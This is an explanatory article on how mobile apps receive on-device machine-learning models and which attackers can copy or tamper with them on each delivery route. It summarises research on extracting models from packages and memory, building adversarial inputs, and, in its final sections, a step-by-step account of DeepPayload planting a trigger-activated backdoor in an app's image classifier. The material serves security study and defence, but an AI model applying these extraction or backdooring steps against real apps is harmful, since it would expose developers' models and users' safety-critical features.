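# How mobile apps obtain their machine-learning models, and the attacks each route allows

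## How a mobile app gets its model

Many mobile apps use machine learning to recognise a face, read the number off a bank card, transcribe speech or draft a reply. An app can either send the photograph or recording to a server, which runs a model and returns the result, or use an on-device model, a trained model that is stored and run on the phone. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 with on-device models and 1,341 that called remote ones. All the security-critical features it found, such as checking that a live person is in front of the camera, used on-device models.

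An on-device model reaches the phone as a file. Its delivery channel is the whole route from the developer to the software that runs the model, including every place where a copy is stored. Someone who can read the file anywhere on that route may be able to steal the model, and someone who can change it may be able to control what the app recognises, accepts or refuses. Who has that access depends heavily on how the app gets its model.

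### The model file and the runtime

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations that combine the input with weights, a large set of numbers fixed by training. The model file stores both the operations and the weights. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for on-device AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also includes in the file's contents a specification of the input and output arrays, and auxiliary material such as class labels or a language model's vocabulary.

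Model file formats differ by maker. Google's LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, uses .tflite files. PyTorch's ExecuTorch uses .pte files, which PyTorch's *pte file format* describes as a header, a serialised program and optional data segments. Many open language models are distributed as .gguf files. For years, Apple's format was .mlmodel, used by its Core ML framework. InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) reports that Apple announced a successor, Core AI, in 2026. Core AI uses .aimodel files.

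To use any of these files, the app needs a runtime, a software library that reads the model file and carries out its computations. PyTorch's *ExecuTorch Runtime Overview* describes one such runtime. It loads the .pte file, matches each operator name in it (for instance "aten::add.out", an addition) to a piece of compiled code, manages the memory and sends some of the work to accelerator chips. It then executes the model in a simple loop over a list of instructions. ExecuTorch uses the weights directly from the file's data, without copying them first.

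So the app's own code contains very little of what the model computes. It passes in an array of numbers and gets another array back. A developer can therefore swap in a better model without changing the code, and anyone else who can replace the model file can swap in a different one. The replacement's inputs and outputs must match what the app expects. Core AI, for example, lets an app check their names, shapes and types before running the model, but a file with the right shapes and the wrong weights would pass that check.

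Developers accept this exposure because local computing has advantages. Apple's *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI* lists privacy, offline use and no charge per inference (one run of the model). Google adds lower latency, because no data has to travel to a server and back, and lower power consumption. Sun and colleagues note that every computation on a user's phone is one that the developer's servers don't have to do. The drawback is that a file that used to stay on the developer's own machines is now on many phones that belong to other people.

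### One classifier, from the developer's machine to a prediction

Google's LiteRT guide uses MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, as its worked example. The model assigns a 224-by-224-pixel image to one of 1,000 classes. Tracing its route into an app shows where the model file is stored and what protects it there.

The developer first converts a trained PyTorch network to a .tflite file with a tool called litert-torch. Developers often shrink the model at this point by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and loses some precision.

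In the simplest case, the developer then puts mobilenet_v2.tflite in the Android project's assets folder, and the build tools pack it with the code and images into the app package. This package is the signed archive from which a phone installs the app (an APK on Android, an IPA on iOS). Alternatively, the developer leaves the file out of the package and uploads it to a server. Google's own sample is on a public web server, and anyone can download it with one command.

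Package signing protects a model that ships inside the app's package. The developer's tools compute a hash of the package, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and sign it with the developer's private key. At installation, Android checks the signature against a certificate in the package. According to the Android Open Source Project, the hash in the current schemes covers everything except the block that holds the signature, so altering a single weight in a bundled model makes the signature invalid. But developers may issue their own certificates without a central authority vouching for them, so a valid signature shows that the package hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the original developer signed it. The check also doesn't cover files that the app fetches after installation.

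The file then has to cross a network. Transport Layer Security, or TLS, is the protocol used for web addresses that begin with "https". In *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, Rescorla sets out what it should provide: the server proves its identity, only the two endpoints can read the data, and nobody can alter the data in transit without detection. These properties should hold even against an attacker who controls the whole network. They depend on the app checking the server's certificate properly, which the standard leaves to the people who design and build the software that uses TLS. TLS protects the file only in transit, so if someone has replaced it on the server, TLS will still deliver the replacement to the phone.

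An app can store the model file on the phone in private or shared storage. Private storage is a directory that the operating system reserves for one app and closes to other ordinary apps. On Android, an app needs no permission to use it, and the system deletes its contents when the user uninstalls the app. Shared storage holds files, such as photographs, documents and downloads, that other apps or the user may read or write, depending on the system version and permissions. Google's *Overview of shared storage* recommends it for data that should remain after the app is uninstalled.

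The app then has to load the model. In Google's example, it does this with LiteRT, using the model's name if the file is in the assets folder or its path if it is elsewhere. LiteRT then prepares the model for the chosen processor. Apple's frameworks do something similar. An app that downloads a Core ML model must compile the .mlmodel file into the .mlmodelc format on the phone before loading it, as Apple's *compileModel(at:)* explains. The compiled version is saved to a temporary location, and Apple advises developers to move it somewhere permanent if the app will need it again. The phone can therefore hold two copies of the model on disk, one in each format, and a third in memory.

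Finally, the app loads the model into memory. To classify a photograph, it sets aside a buffer for three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. That is 150,528 numbers, which take about 0.6 MB at 32 bits each. The app resizes the photograph to fit, writes it into the buffer and calls the run function, which returns 1,000 scores. It then finds the highest score and uses its position to look up the predicted label in a list. The runtime needs the weights in a form it can compute with, so even if the developer encrypts the model file, the app normally decrypts it in memory before running the model.

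### Four routes onto the phone

The classifier could have arrived by any of four routes.

A bundled model ships inside the app package, so the package signature covers it and it is available from the first launch. It changes only when the app is updated, which annoys developers. A programmer writing as xckevin estimates in *Android On-device AI Model Delivery and Version Management* that changing one weight in a bundled model takes at least a week, because the developer has to build a new package, get it through review, release it gradually and wait for users to update.

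On the second route, the app itself downloads the model from a server that the developer runs or rents. In xckevin's system, the server publishes a short record for each model version, listing the compatible app versions, the file size, a checksum (a hash for comparing the received file with the intended one) and a download address. A new model can go out within minutes of a change on the server, and so can a mistake. Somebody once accidentally overwrote an update file on the delivery network, and the app had to fall back to the previous version.

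The app store or the operating system can also supply the model. Google Play, for instance, can deliver large files in "asset packs" separate from the main package. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* describes a framework that lets apps call the same on-device model that powers Apple's own features, so the developer doesn't ship the model or choose when it changes.

Finally, the user can import a model. They download a file to shared storage with a browser, or copy it there from a computer, and then select it in the system's file picker so the app can open it. An app for trying out open language models might well work this way. Its developer may not know which file a user will load, and so can't publish a checksum for it in advance.

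Real apps mix these routes. An app can bundle a small model so that it works at once and download a better one later.

### Why large models leave the package

The size of a model file follows, to a good approximation, from two numbers:

size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model's parameters are essentially its weights. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter (3,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 bytes) and 6 GB at 16 bits.

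Three billion parameters is a realistic size for a model on a phone in 2026. Apple says its current on-device models are AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion. The larger model activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, depending on the request. This saves computation, but the phone presumably still has to store all 20 billion, which would take 10 GB at 4 bits each. An ordinary app seems unlikely to ship a model that large, so it makes more sense for the operating system to keep one copy that every app can use.

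Google's phone-sized open models are Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which it lists at 2.58 GB and 3.65 GB. Google reports that E2B produces around 50 tokens (word fragments) per second on a Samsung S26 Ultra. It also estimates that E2B needs 11.4 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, which implies more than five billion parameters, not the two billion its name suggests. Compression keeps improving, and Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a mobile format that reduces E2B's memory footprint to 1 GB. However, delivery depends on the download size, which is separate from the memory footprint.

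Package size was a reason to deliver models separately even before phones ran language models. Sun and colleagues gave it as the reason some apps fetched their models after installation, and xckevin was working with files of around 200 MB, less than a tenth the size of Gemma 4 E2B. App stores also cap the size of a package. Apple's documentation adds cases where size matters less, such as an app with many features that fetches only the models a particular user needs, or different models for different regions. Bundling is still the obvious choice for a model like MobileNetV2, but mostly not for a language model of several gigabytes, so the largest models tend to be delivered by routes that the signature on the original package doesn't cover.

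### "External storage" is a resting place

Size also affects where an app stores a file. Google warns Android developers that internal storage, which includes each app's private storage, has limited space, and suggests other locations for large amounts of data. The obvious alternative is external storage, a separate volume that may be a removable card but often isn't. It contains the shared storage and a directory for each app. On Android 9 and lower, other apps with the right permission could open those directories, according to Google's *Access app-specific files*; later versions are stricter.

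An app or a user puts a model in external storage after getting it from somewhere else, so external storage is not a source of models in the way that bundling and downloading are. Even if an app downloads a model over a secure TLS connection, once the model is in external storage, its safety depends on who can write to that location.

A model can be exposed to tampering at several points during an update. For example, the server in xckevin's system saves bandwidth by sending only a patch, the difference between the old model and the new one. The app downloads the 30 MB patch, combines it with the 200 MB model already on the phone and writes a new 200 MB file, so the phone temporarily needs about 430 MB. If an app did this in a shared folder, another program with write access could tamper with the old model, the patch or the result. TLS would protect only the patch, and only in transit. xckevin's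 code compares the new file's checksum with the expected value as soon as the file is complete. This catches a damaged patch or a tampered base file, but not a change made after the check and before the app next loads the model.

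## What an attacker needs in order to copy or replace a model

In what researchers call model extraction, an attacker obtains a usable copy of a model from an app, its storage or its memory. A competitor who wants a free copy of a bank's face-recognition model can do this at home, on their own phone. Model replacement means making an app on someone else's phone load a model file that the attacker has chosen or altered. A fraudster who wants the bank's customers to run an altered version of the model therefore has to get the altered file onto the customers' phones.

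Android is designed to prevent changes to the model in a published app, but not to stop people unpacking the app and copying the model. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) treats the code and data in a published app package as public, because a developer who publishes something has implicitly agreed that others may read it. It also expects the contents to be read-only for everyone, and makes protecting them from changes part of the platform's job. A developer who wants to keep the model secret has to arrange that separately.

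### Copying takes one phone

Copying a model is often as easy as downloading an app and decompressing it. Sun and colleagues found that 41% of the apps with on-device models in their collection stored those models unencrypted.

Encryption makes a model harder to copy, but an attacker can still try several methods, none of which requires access to anyone else's phone. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical attacker, Alice, who wants the model from a health app that diagnoses skin cancer, among other conditions. She unpacks the app and finds that the model is encrypted, so she runs the app and searches memory for the decrypted model using Frida, a tool that inserts code into running programs. If the developer keeps the model in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the ordinary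 operating system, Alice can try to intercept the traffic between that area and the rest of the phone. (The paper calls this a communication-based attack, but it doesn't involve the network that delivered the model.) If that fails, she can feed the model chosen inputs, record the outputs and train an imitation.

A copy can be valuable in itself. Sun and colleagues reported that Face++, a supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence. A copy also makes it easier to find adversarial inputs, inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 244 .tflite models taken from real apps, in which the experimenters converted 92.6% of the models into a form that let them calculate which changes to an input would mislead the model. Attacks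 that used this knowledge succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that didn't.

An attacker who copies a model can therefore affect people whose phones they have never touched, since an input that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Sun and colleagues found the same model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, in 81 apps. The attacker still has to get the misleading input to the model.

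To replace a model, an attacker needs write access to its bytes before the runtime on the victim's phone reads them. The attacker doesn't strictly need to read the original, but a convincing replacement will usually start from a copy because it has to give sensible answers most of the time.

### Six attackers

An analyst can install the app on their own phone, unpack it, insert code into it while it runs and take full control of the device. None of this changes the model on anyone else's phone.

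An attacker can also repackage an app, which means unpacking it, changing its contents, signing it with their own key and offering it to other people. Android won't install the altered app over the genuine one. According to Google's *How app updates work*, an update must have the same application ID as the installed version, and either the same signing certificate or a valid proof that the developer has moved to a new key. To install the altered app, the user would have to uninstall the genuine one first, which erases its data. Someone who has never installed the genuine app is an easier target. Mayrhofer and colleagues say that Android trusts whatever key signed an app at its first installation, and that their security model doesn't cover changes made to the app before then.

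Google is making it harder for these distributors to operate by requiring Android developers to verify their identities. The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). They go global in January 2027, and anyone installing an unverified app will face extra steps and a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Distributors can still avoid the rules in some cases. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* (2026) mentions installation through adb, a developer's tool for controlling a phone from a computer, and Techzine's *Google to require registration for Android developers, starting in September* lists some Huawei phones and Amazon Fire tablets as exempt. The rules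 also identify an app's developer without checking its model, so a distributor who registers, or who has somebody else's identity documents, might still get an altered app onto phones.

An attacker on the network path can read or alter traffic between the phone and a server. They might run a fake Wi-Fi access point, a mobile network or a national firewall. Mayrhofer and colleagues assume that such an attacker may control the network completely, and point out that a single choke point in a major network gives access to many devices.

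Another app on the phone has only the permissions that an ordinary app can get, so shared storage is its most likely way in.

An attacker who gets into the delivery server, perhaps with a stolen password for the developer's hosting account, can change the model file there. Every phone that downloads the file afterwards gets the altered version, even over TLS.

Finally, an attacker may have full control of the victim's phone, usually through rooting, which Mayrhofer and colleagues define as modifying the system so that it can start processes outside the usual sandboxing and isolation. Malware that exploits a flaw in the operating system can gain similar control. Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that physical access lets an attacker copy a complete model from storage, but this surely depends on whether the phone is locked and how it encrypts its data.

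### Which attacker can reach which channel

In the table, "read" means getting a usable copy of the model, and "write" means changing the model that a victim's phone loads. The conditions follow Android's rules.

| Attacker | Bundled in the app package | Downloaded by the app into private storage | Supplied by the app store or operating system | Imported by the user or cached in shared storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
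| Analyst with their own phone | Read, from the package or from memory. No write. | Read, after letting the app download it. No write. | Read if the store gives the file to the app; for a system model, only by defeating the system's protections. No write. | Read. No write. |
| Distributor of altered apps | Read, as the analyst does. Write if the victim installs the altered app. | Read, as the analyst does. Write if the victim installs the altered app, for example by changing the download address. | Read, as the analyst does. Write if the victim installs an altered app that loads another file; the system's own copy stays intact. | Read, as the analyst does. Write if the victim installs the altered app. |
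| Someone on the network path | Read if the package travels unprotected. Write only if it is also a first installation. | Neither if the app uses TLS correctly. Otherwise read, and write unless the app checks the file itself. | Neither, unless the store's or system maker's protection fails. | Read and write if the original download is unprotected. Neither once the file is on the phone. |
| Another app on the phone | Read, because Android treats package contents as public. No write. | Neither, unless the app or system has a flaw. | Neither, unless the app or system has a flaw. It may be allowed to run a system model. | Read and write if the system version and its permissions allow. |
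| Intruder on the delivery server | Read. Write only with the developer's signing key or on a first installation. | Read. Write unless the app checks a signature made with a key kept elsewhere. | Read. Write only if the intruder also defeats the store's or system maker's signing. | Read. Write to copies that users haven't yet downloaded. |
| Someone with full control of the victim's phone | Read and write, on disk or in memory. | Read and write, on disk or in memory. | Read and write, except where hardware isolation holds. | Read and write, on disk or in memory. |

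The evidence behind these cells is uneven. Many researchers have done what the analyst does, but far fewer have tried replacing a model. Of the 17 attack studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, only two concern integrity, meaning attacks that make the app's model give wrong results. One, DeepPayload, adds a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger in the input) to models already in apps. The other alters the code that prepares images for the model. The review lists none of the 17 as an attack on a model download or on a file in shared storage, so the table relies mainly on documented access rules for the network, the server and other apps. There are also individual cases from outside machine learning security. The SwiftKey keyboard on Samsung phones fetched language files over an unprotected connection, and in "man-in-the-disk" attacks, one app alters files that another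 keeps in external storage.

### Does the channel determine the attack?

The columns differ enough to suggest that the delivery channel determines which attacks are possible. For replacement, the argument goes like this:

1. To replace a model, an attacker has to change which bytes the victim's runtime loads.
2. Until the runtime loads them, those bytes exist only at the places that make up the delivery channel.
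3. Each of these places has its own rules about who can write there.
4. Therefore the delivery channel determines who can replace the model.

Checks on the file complicate this. If an app verifies a model just before loading it, then it doesn't matter who could have altered the file earlier. A more exact version of the conclusion would be:

attackers who can replace the model = everyone who can write to it at any point after the last sound check

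A check is sound only if the attacker can't also change the expected value or the code that makes the comparison. Without a sound check, anyone who can write anywhere on the route can replace the model.

No similar argument applies to copying, because the attacker chooses which phone to attack and almost every channel delivers the model to a phone that anyone can buy.

#### A decrypted model in memory

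Sun and colleagues built a tool to extract encrypted models from running apps. They tried it on 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 of them and extracted models from 18. That is 62% of the apps in which the feature ran, though the paper gives 66%. In many of the other apps, the feature didn't run for mundane reasons, such as the app requiring a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region. For 12 of the 15 extracted models that the paper describes individually, the tool copied the model just before the app released the memory that held it.

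How the model had reached the phone made no difference to this attack, because the app would have decrypted it in memory whether the developer had bundled it or sent it over a perfect TLS connection to private storage. Nearly all delivery channels end with the model in memory, so this exposure can't explain any difference between them. How the developer protects the model while it is in use seems to matter more. The tool failed on 11 of the 29 apps, and Huang and colleagues describe model stealing as "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption methods and frameworks.

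The same memory is much harder to reach on a victim's phone. Android gives each app control of its own memory and lets an outside process debug the app only if the developer has marked it as debuggable. An attacker would normally need full control of the phone to read or change the model in memory.

#### A downloaded model in shared storage

The possible attacks on a downloaded model depend on where the app stores it, as well as on the network and the server. If the app caches the file in a shared folder, another app can later overwrite it. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that in Android's security model, apps control the data in their private directories, but the user controls the data in shared storage.

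This case is a problem for the argument only if "channel" means the way the file arrived. If it means the whole route, including every place where the file is stored, premise 2 already covers the shared folder. But then labels like "bundled" and "downloaded" are a poor guide to an app's security unless you also know where the file is stored.

#### A bundled model that an update overrides

When an app switches from its bundled model to a better one it has downloaded, the package signature remains valid but doesn't cover the model the app now loads. The app is then exposed to the same attacks as any app that uses a downloaded model, and anyone who inspects only the package will misjudge that exposure.

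An app can have several channels for obtaining its model at the same time, and its code decides which one to use. An attacker on the network path who can't forge an update may still be able to influence which version runs by blocking the update. The phone then keeps using the old model, with any flaw the update was meant to fix.

#### How far the claim holds

For replacement, the claim holds reasonably well if "channel" means the whole route taken by the file the app loads, and any checks along the way. The claim must also exclude attackers who control the operating system or the app's code, because they can make the app load a different file whatever the channel.

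An attacker who controls an app's code may not need to copy or replace its model. In a study of image preparation that Tsiatsikas and colleagues include, attackers inserted code that changed images before they reached the model. The attack worked on 81.56% of 320 apps that used Google's ML Kit. Huang and colleagues add that it relied on repackaging the apps and left the models unmodified. Even a perfect check of the model file would therefore not have detected it.

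Whichever channel delivers a model, a patient analyst can expect to find a usable copy somewhere on their own phone, though the channel affects how convenient the work is. A model that stays inside the operating system may be an exception.

### Whose phone is it?

Huang and colleagues classify attackers by the part of the system they act on and judge how practical each type is. An input-level attacker controls what goes into the model, such as the camera image. A model-level attacker has access to the model file, and an execution-level attacker observes or interferes with the model while it runs.

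They consider the input-level attacker less practical, since the phone's user normally controls the input. Model-level attackers are "often more practical", because they can analyse, extract or modify the model from "an attacker-controlled installation". The execution-level attacker falls in between, because the attack is practical on the attacker's own phone but harder on someone else's.

The owner of the phone matters for the execution-level attacker but, oddly, not for the model-level one. An attacker can analyse or extract a model entirely on their own phone, but modifying it there changes only their own copy. Huang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes the model from a traffic-sign recognition system, adds a backdoor, reassembles the system and then puts triggers on real signs. The backdoor is only in the attacker's copy, so the altered signs won't affect drivers who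 use the genuine system unless the attacker also finds a way to get the new model to them.

The paper's discussion of attacks that alter individual weights has the same gap. It describes the main difficulty as precision "rather than access", since the attacker has to find the few weights that matter among a very large number. That is fair when attackers work on their own phones, but on a victim's phone they first need access to the model. For a bundled model from Google Play, this might mean persuading the victim to uninstall the real app and install a fake one.

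Huang and colleagues warn that being able to reach a local model doesn't make an attack on the deployed system feasible. They also call repackaging an impracticable and detectable way to deliver adversarial attacks once a system is on users' phones. If the same caution is applied to replacing a model, copying and replacement have to be ranked separately. Copying stays near the top of the ranking, while the position of replacement depends on how the app gets its model. Replacement might be quite easy if the app downloads its model over an unprotected connection, and very hard if the app loads only what came in its signed package.

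In one situation, an attacker can deceive someone else by controlling only their own installation. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps with on-device models. The loan apps use face recognition to compare a short video of the applicant with the photograph on an identity card. A fraudster who applies in another person's name owns the phone, points the camera and can alter the app or its model. The person named on the loan may never have installed the app. Here the user is the input-level attacker, whom Huang and colleagues consider less practical. Whether the fraud works depends on what the lender's server checks for itself.

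## Models bundled in the app package

Researchers know more about bundled models than about models that apps obtain by any other route, mostly because anyone can download an app package and open it. A few groups have also altered bundled models, and in some cases put them back into the apps, but only in their own laboratories.

### Finding models in 46,753 apps

A survey by Sun and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, covered 12,711 apps from Google Play and 34,042 from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Those apps are now more than five years old, so the survey's figures are historical.

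Sun and colleagues wrote a tool called ModelXRay to find models in app packages automatically. It first searches an app's compiled libraries for words such as "tensorflow", "caffe" and "ncnn", which indicate a machine-learning framework. It then looks for model files, which are hard to identify by name alone. Of 100 machine-learning apps the researchers checked by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention, and the most common extension for model files on both Google Play and 360 Mobile Assistant was .bin, which many other kinds of file also use. The tool therefore also accepts files with arbitrary names if their path contains a word like "models". It drops files of 8 KB or less, files with unlikely extensions such as .jpg, and files from apps that contain no machine-learning library.

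Deciding whether a model is encrypted takes another step. An earlier study had counted a model as encrypted if the framework couldn't parse it, but that misclassifies ordinary models in unusual formats. ModelXRay measures the file's entropy instead, a number that shows how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values:

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the fraction of the file's bytes with value i. H is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. A file that used only 16 values, equally often, would score 4. Good encryption makes bytes look random, so an encrypted file scores close to 8. Unencrypted models from 360 Mobile Assistant typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99. Compressed files also score close to 8, so the tool recognises them by their file type and excludes them.

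The test makes mistakes in both directions. The threshold of 7.99 was the average score of the encrypted models that the researchers had sampled, so some encrypted files presumably fall just below it. Very small files are especially likely to, since even 8 KB of random bytes would usually score about 7.98. The researchers also later examined 23 Google Play apps that the tool had marked as encrypted and found that two did not use encryption. Neither kind of error looks large enough to change the overall findings.

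The tool also misses some apps that use machine learning. In a trial on 219 apps with machine learning and 219 without, it raised no false alarms but missed 30. The paper reports a false negative rate of 6.8%, which is 30 out of all 438 apps, but the rate is 13.7% of the 219 apps with machine learning. The survey therefore probably undercounts machine learning, and it can't examine models outside the package (109 apps had a machine-learning library but no model).

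### Who encrypted their models

Of the 1,468 apps, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection. Some developers obfuscate their models, for example by removing layer names, but a thief can run an obfuscated model without understanding it.

The 41% depends heavily on where the apps came from. 360 Mobile Assistant supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, and 66% of those encrypted their models. On Google Play, only 26% did. The Google Play figure is more relevant to readers outside China, although it rests on only 178 apps. Encryption also seems to have depended heavily on whose software an app used. More than 79% of the apps that used the framework of SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those that used TensorFlow or Tencent's NCNN. Sun and colleagues think this is partly because encryption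 libraries were available for SenseTime's framework.

An app can contain several models, and counting models instead of apps makes protection look rarer. The survey found that most models, 4,254 of 6,522, were unprotected. The paper reports this as 77%, but the counts give 65%. The 77% may come from another comparison, since 23% of the distinct models on Google Play were protected, which leaves 77% unprotected.

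Encrypted models were also widely shared. Only 22% were unique to one app, and on 360 Mobile Assistant only 19% were. Most of this sharing is probably legitimate, because many developers buy the same model from the same supplier. But Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies used. Suppliers' software often checks the licence before it decrypts the model, but developers ship the licence file unprotected in the app package. A thief might therefore be able to make the supplier's software work in another app by copying the licence, without breaking the encryption.

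### Recovering decrypted models from memory

Sun and colleagues recovered models from 18 of 82 apps with a tool called ModelXtractor, which checks blocks of memory as a running app releases them. By then the app has loaded and decrypted the whole model, and the tool has only a few memory-release functions to monitor. To avoid slowing the app too much, it waits until the machine-learning library has loaded and ignores blocks too small to hold a model. If this fails, it can copy the app's entire working memory, or intercept the functions that load models, decrypt them or manage memory in a non-standard way.

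That leaves memory blocks, one of which may be a model. Most model formats are easy to recognise. A TensorFlow Lite file usually contains the letters "TFL2" or "TFL3", and models in Protobuf, a format used by TensorFlow and Caffe, usually contain layer names such as "conv1" and "relu". For unknown formats, the researchers looked for a block exactly the same size as the encrypted file, because programmers almost always set aside that much space for the decrypted version. Where a public parser existed, they used it to check that the block was a model.

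By comparing hashes of the encrypted files, Sun and colleagues found 347 apps that used the same models as the 18 apps, with the same protection. They describe these as 43% of the apps with protected models, but 347 of 866 is 40%. This share doesn't come from a random sample. They chose the 23 Google Play apps at random, but picked the 59 Chinese apps partly because their models were popular, and a popular model exposes many apps at once. Still, 40% is a minimum for what the attack could reach, because they never tried it on most of the encrypted models.

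The researchers allowed two hours for each app, and extracting a model from some camera apps took less than an hour. A few developers had put more effort into protection. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted that too, but the tool found the opened archive and a decrypted model in memory. A text-recognition app ran its model in a customised browser window, using encrypted JavaScript. The usual method failed, but the researchers found the model in a copy of the app's memory. The developers of a malware detector left the model unencrypted and hid the list of more than a thousand features that it takes as input. The researchers intercepted the function that decrypted the list.

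Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large vendors, including Google, Facebook, Tencent and SenseTime, and five replied. One hadn't known its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect them.

### What researchers have done with copies since

Later tools such as AdvDroid and DeMistify automated more of the extraction, but what an attacker can do with a copy has changed more. Mobile frameworks can run a model but often can't calculate its gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. Attackers use gradients to find the changes that will fool the model. Without them, attackers have to use a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it will also fool the real one.

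*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Liu, 2024) describes REOM, the tool mentioned earlier that raised attack success from about 10% to 89%. REOM converts a TensorFlow Lite model back into a form that supports gradients. The changes to the input could also be a hundred times smaller (0.01 instead of 1.0 on the paper's scale), making them much harder to notice. A similar tool, TIM, also rebuilds the app's code for preparing inputs. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that TIM found potential weaknesses in 47% of the commercial apps it tested.

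An attacker may not need to work out gradients for the app's own model. Developers often start from a public model and fine-tune it, training it a little further for their own task. An attacker can identify the public model and use it to design misleading inputs. Huang and colleagues report that this attack succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. Fine-tuned models are common. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extracted 89 TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite models from 66 of 38,387 apps collected from Google Play and 360 Mobile Assistant. Most were fine-tuned versions of MobileNet V1 or V2. These numbers can't be used to update the 41% figure, because the researchers discarded every file that wouldn't load, which would include encrypted models.

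Much less is known about iPhones. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, explain that iOS app files are hard to obtain and analyse, and that nobody had previously studied the models in them. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, the researchers identified Core ML models by their file extensions, then used the Android versions of the same apps to prepare attacks on the iOS versions. A model shipped on both systems is therefore only as well protected as the copy on the less strict system.

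Defences have improved too. The tool ModelObfuscator hides a model's structure and weights, but attackers who watched the app run could get around it. Its successor, DynaMO, reduced the share of extractable weights from 98.76% to 52.52%, but used 28.1% more memory. CustomDLCoder turns the model into C and C++ code, so there is no model file for an attacker to find. However, another group has rebuilt models from compiled programs produced by a different tool. Huang and colleagues point out that all obfuscation has a basic limit, because the hidden pieces must still combine into the original model when an authorised user runs the app.

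Trusted execution environments avoid this problem in principle, because the model never has to appear in ordinary memory. But Sun and colleagues found that 797 apps in their collection used the phone's graphics processor, which such an environment couldn't easily reach. More recent designs support accelerators. TZ-LLM, for example, keeps a language model inside the trusted environment and lets it use the phone's neural processor, but the wait before the first token is 5.2% to 28.3% longer. Huang and colleagues say that mobile platforms still lack a widely adopted system of this kind that developers could use without extra work.

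### How DeepPayload adds a backdoor

Altering a bundled model is harder than copying it, at least if the attacker wants it to keep working. Attackers usually add a backdoor by training the model to respond to a trigger. In the BadNets attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and gives them false labels, so the model learns to associate the two. Someone who has only the file from an app package has neither the training data nor a model in a trainable format.

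*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a second, much smaller network, called the trigger detector. The detector takes the same image as input and estimates the probability that it contains the trigger. If the probability is high enough, the altered model outputs a result the attacker chose in advance. Otherwise, it outputs the original model's result.

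The detector has to recognise a real object anywhere in a photograph, at any size, from very few examples. The researchers took five photographs of each trigger and pasted randomly stretched, resized and brightened copies into 13,394 ordinary images from ImageNet, a public collection. They pasted other objects into further copies of the images so that the detector wouldn't respond to everything pasted in. The network uses global max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response to each pattern, wherever it occurs. It does this at several scales, from patches of 7 by 7 pixels up to 91 by 91, so a small trigger in one corner can have as much effect as a large one. Training took about an hour. The finished detector has 30,625 parameters, compared with 3.5 million in MobileNetV2.

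The attacker then opens the model file as a graph of operations and finds the input, which no other operation feeds into, and the output, which feeds into no other operation. The attacker adds a bypass between them that resizes the image to 160 by 160 pixels, runs the detector and chooses between the two answers. Some frameworks find the output by name, so the attacker gives the new output the old one's name. The attacker then compiles the graph back into a model file, which the app can use without any change to its code.

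Choosing between the answers is awkward, because neural networks have no equivalent of an "if" statement. DeepPayload does it with arithmetic:

y = a·m + b·(1 − m)

Here a is the attacker's answer, b is the original model's answer, and m is a mask that should be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it isn't. Li and colleagues say that the mask should switch when the detector's estimate, x, exceeds 0.5, but the formula they print is

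m = sign(relu(x))

The relu function turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and sign then turns any positive number into 1. This mask switches at 0. To make it switch at 0.5, the formula needs a subtraction:

m = sign(relu(x − 0.5))

Suppose the model classifies pictures of cats and dogs, and the attacker wants it to output "dog" whenever a red warning icon appears. The attacker sets a to (0.01, 0.99), meaning 1% cat and 99% dog. For a photo of a cat, the original model gives b = (0.90, 0.10).

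If the icon is in the picture and the detector gives x = 0.8, then x − 0.5 = 0.3, so m = 1. The result is

y = (0.01, 0.99)·1 + (0.90, 0.10)·0 = (0.01, 0.99)

and the model calls the cat a dog. If there is no icon and the detector gives x = 0.2, then x − 0.5 = −0.3. The relu function turns this into 0, so m = 0 and

y = (0.01, 0.99)·0 + (0.90, 0.10)·1 = (0.90, 0.10)

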